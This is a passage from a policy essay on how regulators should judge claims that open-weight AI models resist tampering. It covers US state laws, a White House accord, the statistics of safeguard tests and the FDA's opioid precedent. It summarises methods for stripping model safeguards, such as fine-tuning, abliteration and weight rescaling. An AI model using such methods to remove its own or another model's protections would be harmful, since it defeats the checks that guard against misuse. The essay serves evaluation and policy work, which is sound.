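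The bill treated a modified copy as a derivative of the original unless someone had fine-tuned it with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, at a cost of more than $10 million. The longest *Deep Ignorance* attack used less than a two-millionth of that computation. The original developer would therefore have had duties for practically every tampered copy people now make. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, mainly because it selected models by size and cost rather than by how people used them.

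A year later Newsom signed Senate Bill 53, which took effect in January 2026 and relies on disclosure. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10²⁶ operations must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework has to explain how they apply safeguards against catastrophic risk and how they use third parties to assess whether those safeguards work. It doesn't have to include a fine-tuning test or set a minimum level of resistance to tampering.

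SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from a developer's frontier models, or about how the developer manages that risk. Large developers face penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A company that announced tamper-resistant safeguards after testing them only with prompts could violate this rule. But the law exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances, so a company that sincerely ran a weak test might avoid a penalty. That defence should become harder to use as more re-tests are published, because developers can no longer plausibly claim not to know that testing with a single seed or a short attack proves little.

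The rule has two larger gaps. A developer that says nothing about tampering can't mislead anyone about it, so the safest legal course may be to make no testable claim. The computing threshold also excludes important models. OpenAI used 2.1 million H100 hours for gpt-oss-120b. Even at the chip's top speed for 16-bit arithmetic, that comes to about 7.5 × 10²⁴ operations, which is less than a tenth of California's threshold and also below the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk.

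New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The version legislators passed in June 2025 would have required large developers to test whether someone could modify a model in ways that increased the risk of critical harm. It would also have banned releases that created an unreasonable risk of such harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after legislators agreed to amendments that brought it close to California's SB 53. The final law adds a state oversight office, a 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents, and penalties of up to $3 million for repeated violations. Like SB 53, it punishes false statements but sets no standard for tamper resistance.

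### The White House accord

In September 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump. "Super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general. In *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026), Reuters reported that the six had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

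Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI are among the six, and all four publish open-weight models. The announced deadlines include no test of safeguards against tampering. The control standards could still add one, for example by requiring auditors to confirm which weights the company tested, who attacked them and with what budget. If auditors check only that the company followed its own procedures, it could pass with a poor tampering test.

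### Who should have to prove what

These rules don't specify how much a developer should have to prove. In *Open-Source AI Is Uniquely Dangerous* (2024), David Evan Harris, a former Meta researcher, proposes pausing new open releases until developers meet a list of requirements in ways that stop bad actors from easily removing the safety features. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues argue more generally in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024) that developers of the most advanced AI should carry the burden of proof, as companies in aviation and medical devices do.

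Critics could object that nobody can currently meet such a standard, so it amounts to a ban on open weights. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li made a related argument against SB 1047 in *Fortune* in August 2024, writing that developers could not predict every use of their models and that the bill would hold back open development. The software industry association SIIA asked NIST to label practices "aspirational" where no technical guidance exists for carrying them out.

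The objection is sound when applied to a demand for proof that no attacker can ever succeed. Casper and colleagues hold that practical defences can only make harmful fine-tuning sufficiently onerous. The objection has less force against a demand for evidence about a stated attacker and budget, because a developer can at least test that claim. It doesn't apply to a developer whose worst-case capability test finds little danger. Supporters of demanding strong proof should admit that it would block most releases today of models that would be dangerous without their safeguards.

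Regulators can also ask how much a release adds to existing risk. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) recommended this approach in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024). It found too little evidence to justify restrictions at the time and proposed that the government keep monitoring the risks. SIIA (2024) supported the test, quoting NTIA's aim of avoiding rules for open models "unduly stricter" than those for comparable systems.

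The result depends on what the regulator compares the model with, and a baseline of rival open models keeps rising. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that people can get in similar form from a source other than a foundation model, so a developer can point to a textbook but not to a competitor's chatbot.

The EU Code lets developers compare a new model with a reference model, but only under certain conditions. The reference model must have gone on the market before the Code appeared or have passed a full risk assessment, and the developer must know enough about its design and safeguards. The new model's scores may be no higher than the reference model's, apart from a negligible margin or minor gains that don't materially increase the risk. These limits make it hard for a series of small increases to add up to a large one.

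In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that defences against misuse must lie mainly outside the model, because whether a use is harmful depends on context the model doesn't have. For biological weapons, that could mean checking orders for synthetic DNA.

A regulator could reasonably adopt this view for refusals, given the evidence that people remove them within days. But the view doesn't settle whether to allow a release. Someone who accepts it could conclude that the model's safeguards are unnecessary because outside defences will work, or that a dangerous model should stay closed because those defences will fail.

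### What a passed test is worth

A regulator who has to judge a safeguard needs to know how much a passed test should change the decision. That depends on how often weak defences pass the same test.

Suppose a developer presents a new defence, and the regulator gives it a 20% chance of being durable. All the figures in this example are invented, though 20% may be generous given how many defences have failed. The developer could run its own short test, which 95% of durable defences and 70% of weak ones pass. Or an outside team could run a demanding one, which 90% of durable defences and 10% of weak ones pass. It helps to imagine 1,000 such defences, of which 200 are durable:

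| | Developer's test | Outside test |
|---|---|---|
| Durable defences that pass | 190 of 200 | 180 of 200 |
| Weak defences that pass | 560 of 800 | 80 of 800 |
| All that pass | 750 | 260 |
| Share of passes that are durable | 25% | 69% |

Passing the developer's test raises the chance that a defence is durable from 20% to 25%, which should hardly affect the decision. Passing the outside test raises it to 69%, so the outside test is far more informative, even though it wrongly fails twice as many durable defences.

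The same result follows from odds. A 20% chance is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. To update them, the regulator multiplies by the pass rate of durable defences divided by the pass rate of weak ones:

developer's test: 0.25 × (0.95 / 0.70) ≈ 0.34, or 25%

outside test: 0.25 × (0.90 / 0.10) = 2.25, or 69%

A developer could try to make up for weak tests by running many of them. About seven passes on tests like the developer's would match one pass on the outside test, but only if the seven were independent. Twenty of TAR's 28 biology attacks used the same approach, so they counted for far fewer than twenty independent tests.

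Selective reporting can remove even the small value of the weak test. If the developer runs it three times and reports only the best result, and the runs are independent, 97% of weak defences will pass at least once (1 − 0.3³). Nearly all durable ones will too, so the reported pass leaves the regulator's estimate at about 20%. A regulator should therefore ask for the results of every run, or have the developer register the test in advance.

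Regulators can partly measure how often weak defences pass by having an outside team run the proposed test on the many defences that researchers have already broken. If none of 15 broken defences passed, the pass rate for weak defences could still be as high as 18%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, rather than 10%, passing the outside test would raise the chance of durability only to about 55%. The real rate for new defences could be even higher, because testers already know how to break the old ones.

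The pass rate for durable defences is harder to measure, because nobody has a collection of defences known to be durable. But it matters less: even if every durable defence passed the outside test, a defence that passed would have a 71% chance of being durable instead of 69%.

### The cost of each mistake

Whether 69% is enough depends on what a mistake would cost. Let *A* be the cost of allowing a release whose safeguard turns out to be weak, *B* the cost of blocking one whose safeguard is durable, and *p* the chance that it is durable. Allowing the release has the lower expected cost if

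(1 − *p*) · *A* < *p* · *B*, which means *p* > *A* / (*A* + *B*)

| Wrongly allowing costs | Chance of durability needed |
|---|---|
| The same as wrongly blocking | 50% |
| 3 times as much | 75% |
| 10 times as much | 91% |
| 100 times as much | 99% |

At 69%, the regulator should allow the release only if wrongly allowing it would do less than 2.25 times as much harm as wrongly blocking it. Passing a second, independent outside test with the same pass rates would raise the chance to 95%, and passing a third would raise it to over 99%. Independence is again difficult to achieve, because two teams that both rely on fine-tuning could be fooled by the same obstacle. The second team should therefore begin with other methods, such as abliteration or rescaling the weights.

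A worst-case capability test changes *A* but not *p*. If the model can do little harm without its safeguards, *A* is small and the regulator can accept a doubtful defence. If the model could help a novice cause an epidemic, *A* could be thousands of times larger than *B*, and no plausible series of tests would be enough. Evidence about marginal risk also lowers *A*, because attackers with equally dangerous alternatives gain less from the release.

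Regulators can easily underestimate *B*. Blocking a release deprives researchers of a model they could study freely, and Casper and colleagues say the release of DeepSeek R1 made independent safety research possible on a nearly state-of-the-art model. It also leaves more power with the few companies that control the best closed models. But much of this harm comes from delay, since a regulator can allow a blocked release six months later. Regulators can't reverse a release they wrongly allowed, which is a reason to wait when a better test is nearly ready.

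### The precedent of abuse-deterrent opioids

Drug regulators have faced a similar problem. Some people crush or dissolve opioid painkillers to snort or inject them for a stronger effect, so manufacturers developed pills that are harder to manipulate. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explained how to test these pills in *Abuse-Deterrent Opioids* (2015). The agency avoided the term "tamper-resistant", which it already used for packaging, and defined abuse deterrence as a meaningful reduction in abuse, even if some abuse remains possible.

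The guidance describes four kinds of evidence, each of which has a rough equivalent for AI models:

| FDA evidence | Question about the drug | Equivalent for a model |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory manipulation | How much effort does it take to defeat the pill? | Tampering attacks at different budgets |
| Drug levels in the body | How quickly does the manipulated drug act? | Dangerous capability after the attack |
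| Clinical abuse studies | How much do experienced users like the manipulated drug? | How much the tampered model helps a novice |
| Post-market studies | Does abuse fall in the real world? | Tracking of modified copies and misuse |

The laboratory studies closely resemble a good tampering test. Testers should know how the pill works and which methods abusers can use, and they should test the version that will be sold. They should also compare it with other products, much as tampering tests need an undefended baseline.

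The FDA also limited what manufacturers could claim. The label it approved in 2013 for reformulated OxyContin describes the pill as difficult to inject and likely to reduce snorting, but warns that abuse by injection, snorting or swallowing is still possible. A similar label for a model with filtered training data might read: "The filtering is expected to slow fine-tuning on biology papers and has been tested up to 305 million tokens. Users can still get help by putting the papers in the prompt." A buyer would learn more from this than from "tamper-resistant", and an attorney general could check whether it was true.

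The opioid Opana ER shows why the post-market studies mattered. In 2012 its manufacturer, Endo, introduced a version meant to be harder to crush. The FDA refused to let Endo call it abuse-deterrent in 2013, because people could still prepare it for injection, but allowed it to stay on sale. Later data indicated that many people who abused the drug had switched from snorting it to injecting it. In rural Indiana, more than 180 people caught HIV in an outbreak linked to injecting the drug. In June 2017 the FDA asked Endo to withdraw it, and Endo agreed the next month. It was the first time the FDA had sought to remove an opioid from the market because of the consequences of abuse.

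The reformulation made one route harder and pushed people towards a more dangerous one. Laboratory tests could measure how difficult each route was, but not which one people would choose. Defences for AI models can backfire too. SpecDef made one fine-tuning attack much faster when its multiplier was too small. A regulator should therefore ask for results from every major type of attack, with and without the defence, not only from the attack the defence was built to stop.

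People can also switch products. *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes* (Alpert, Powell and Pacula, 2018) found that the new OxyContin reduced misuse of that drug but led many users to switch to heroin. Heroin deaths rose most in the states where OxyContin misuse had been highest. An attacker who can't break one model can likewise download another, so a durable safeguard may prevent little harm while equally capable unprotected models are available.

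The FDA could wait to learn how Opana ER failed in use because it could end sales, and the remaining pills would be used up or returned by pharmacies. Even so, the process took more than five years, and people were harmed in the meantime. If regulators took the same approach to open weights, they would discover the failure but could not end the supply.

A regulator has to obtain as much as possible of the evidence that would normally emerge after release before the weights are public. It could require staged access or a public test of a smaller model before approving full release, and watch which tampering methods people try when the obvious ones fail. Neither would reproduce a full release, but both would take place while the regulator could still refuse permission to publish the main model.
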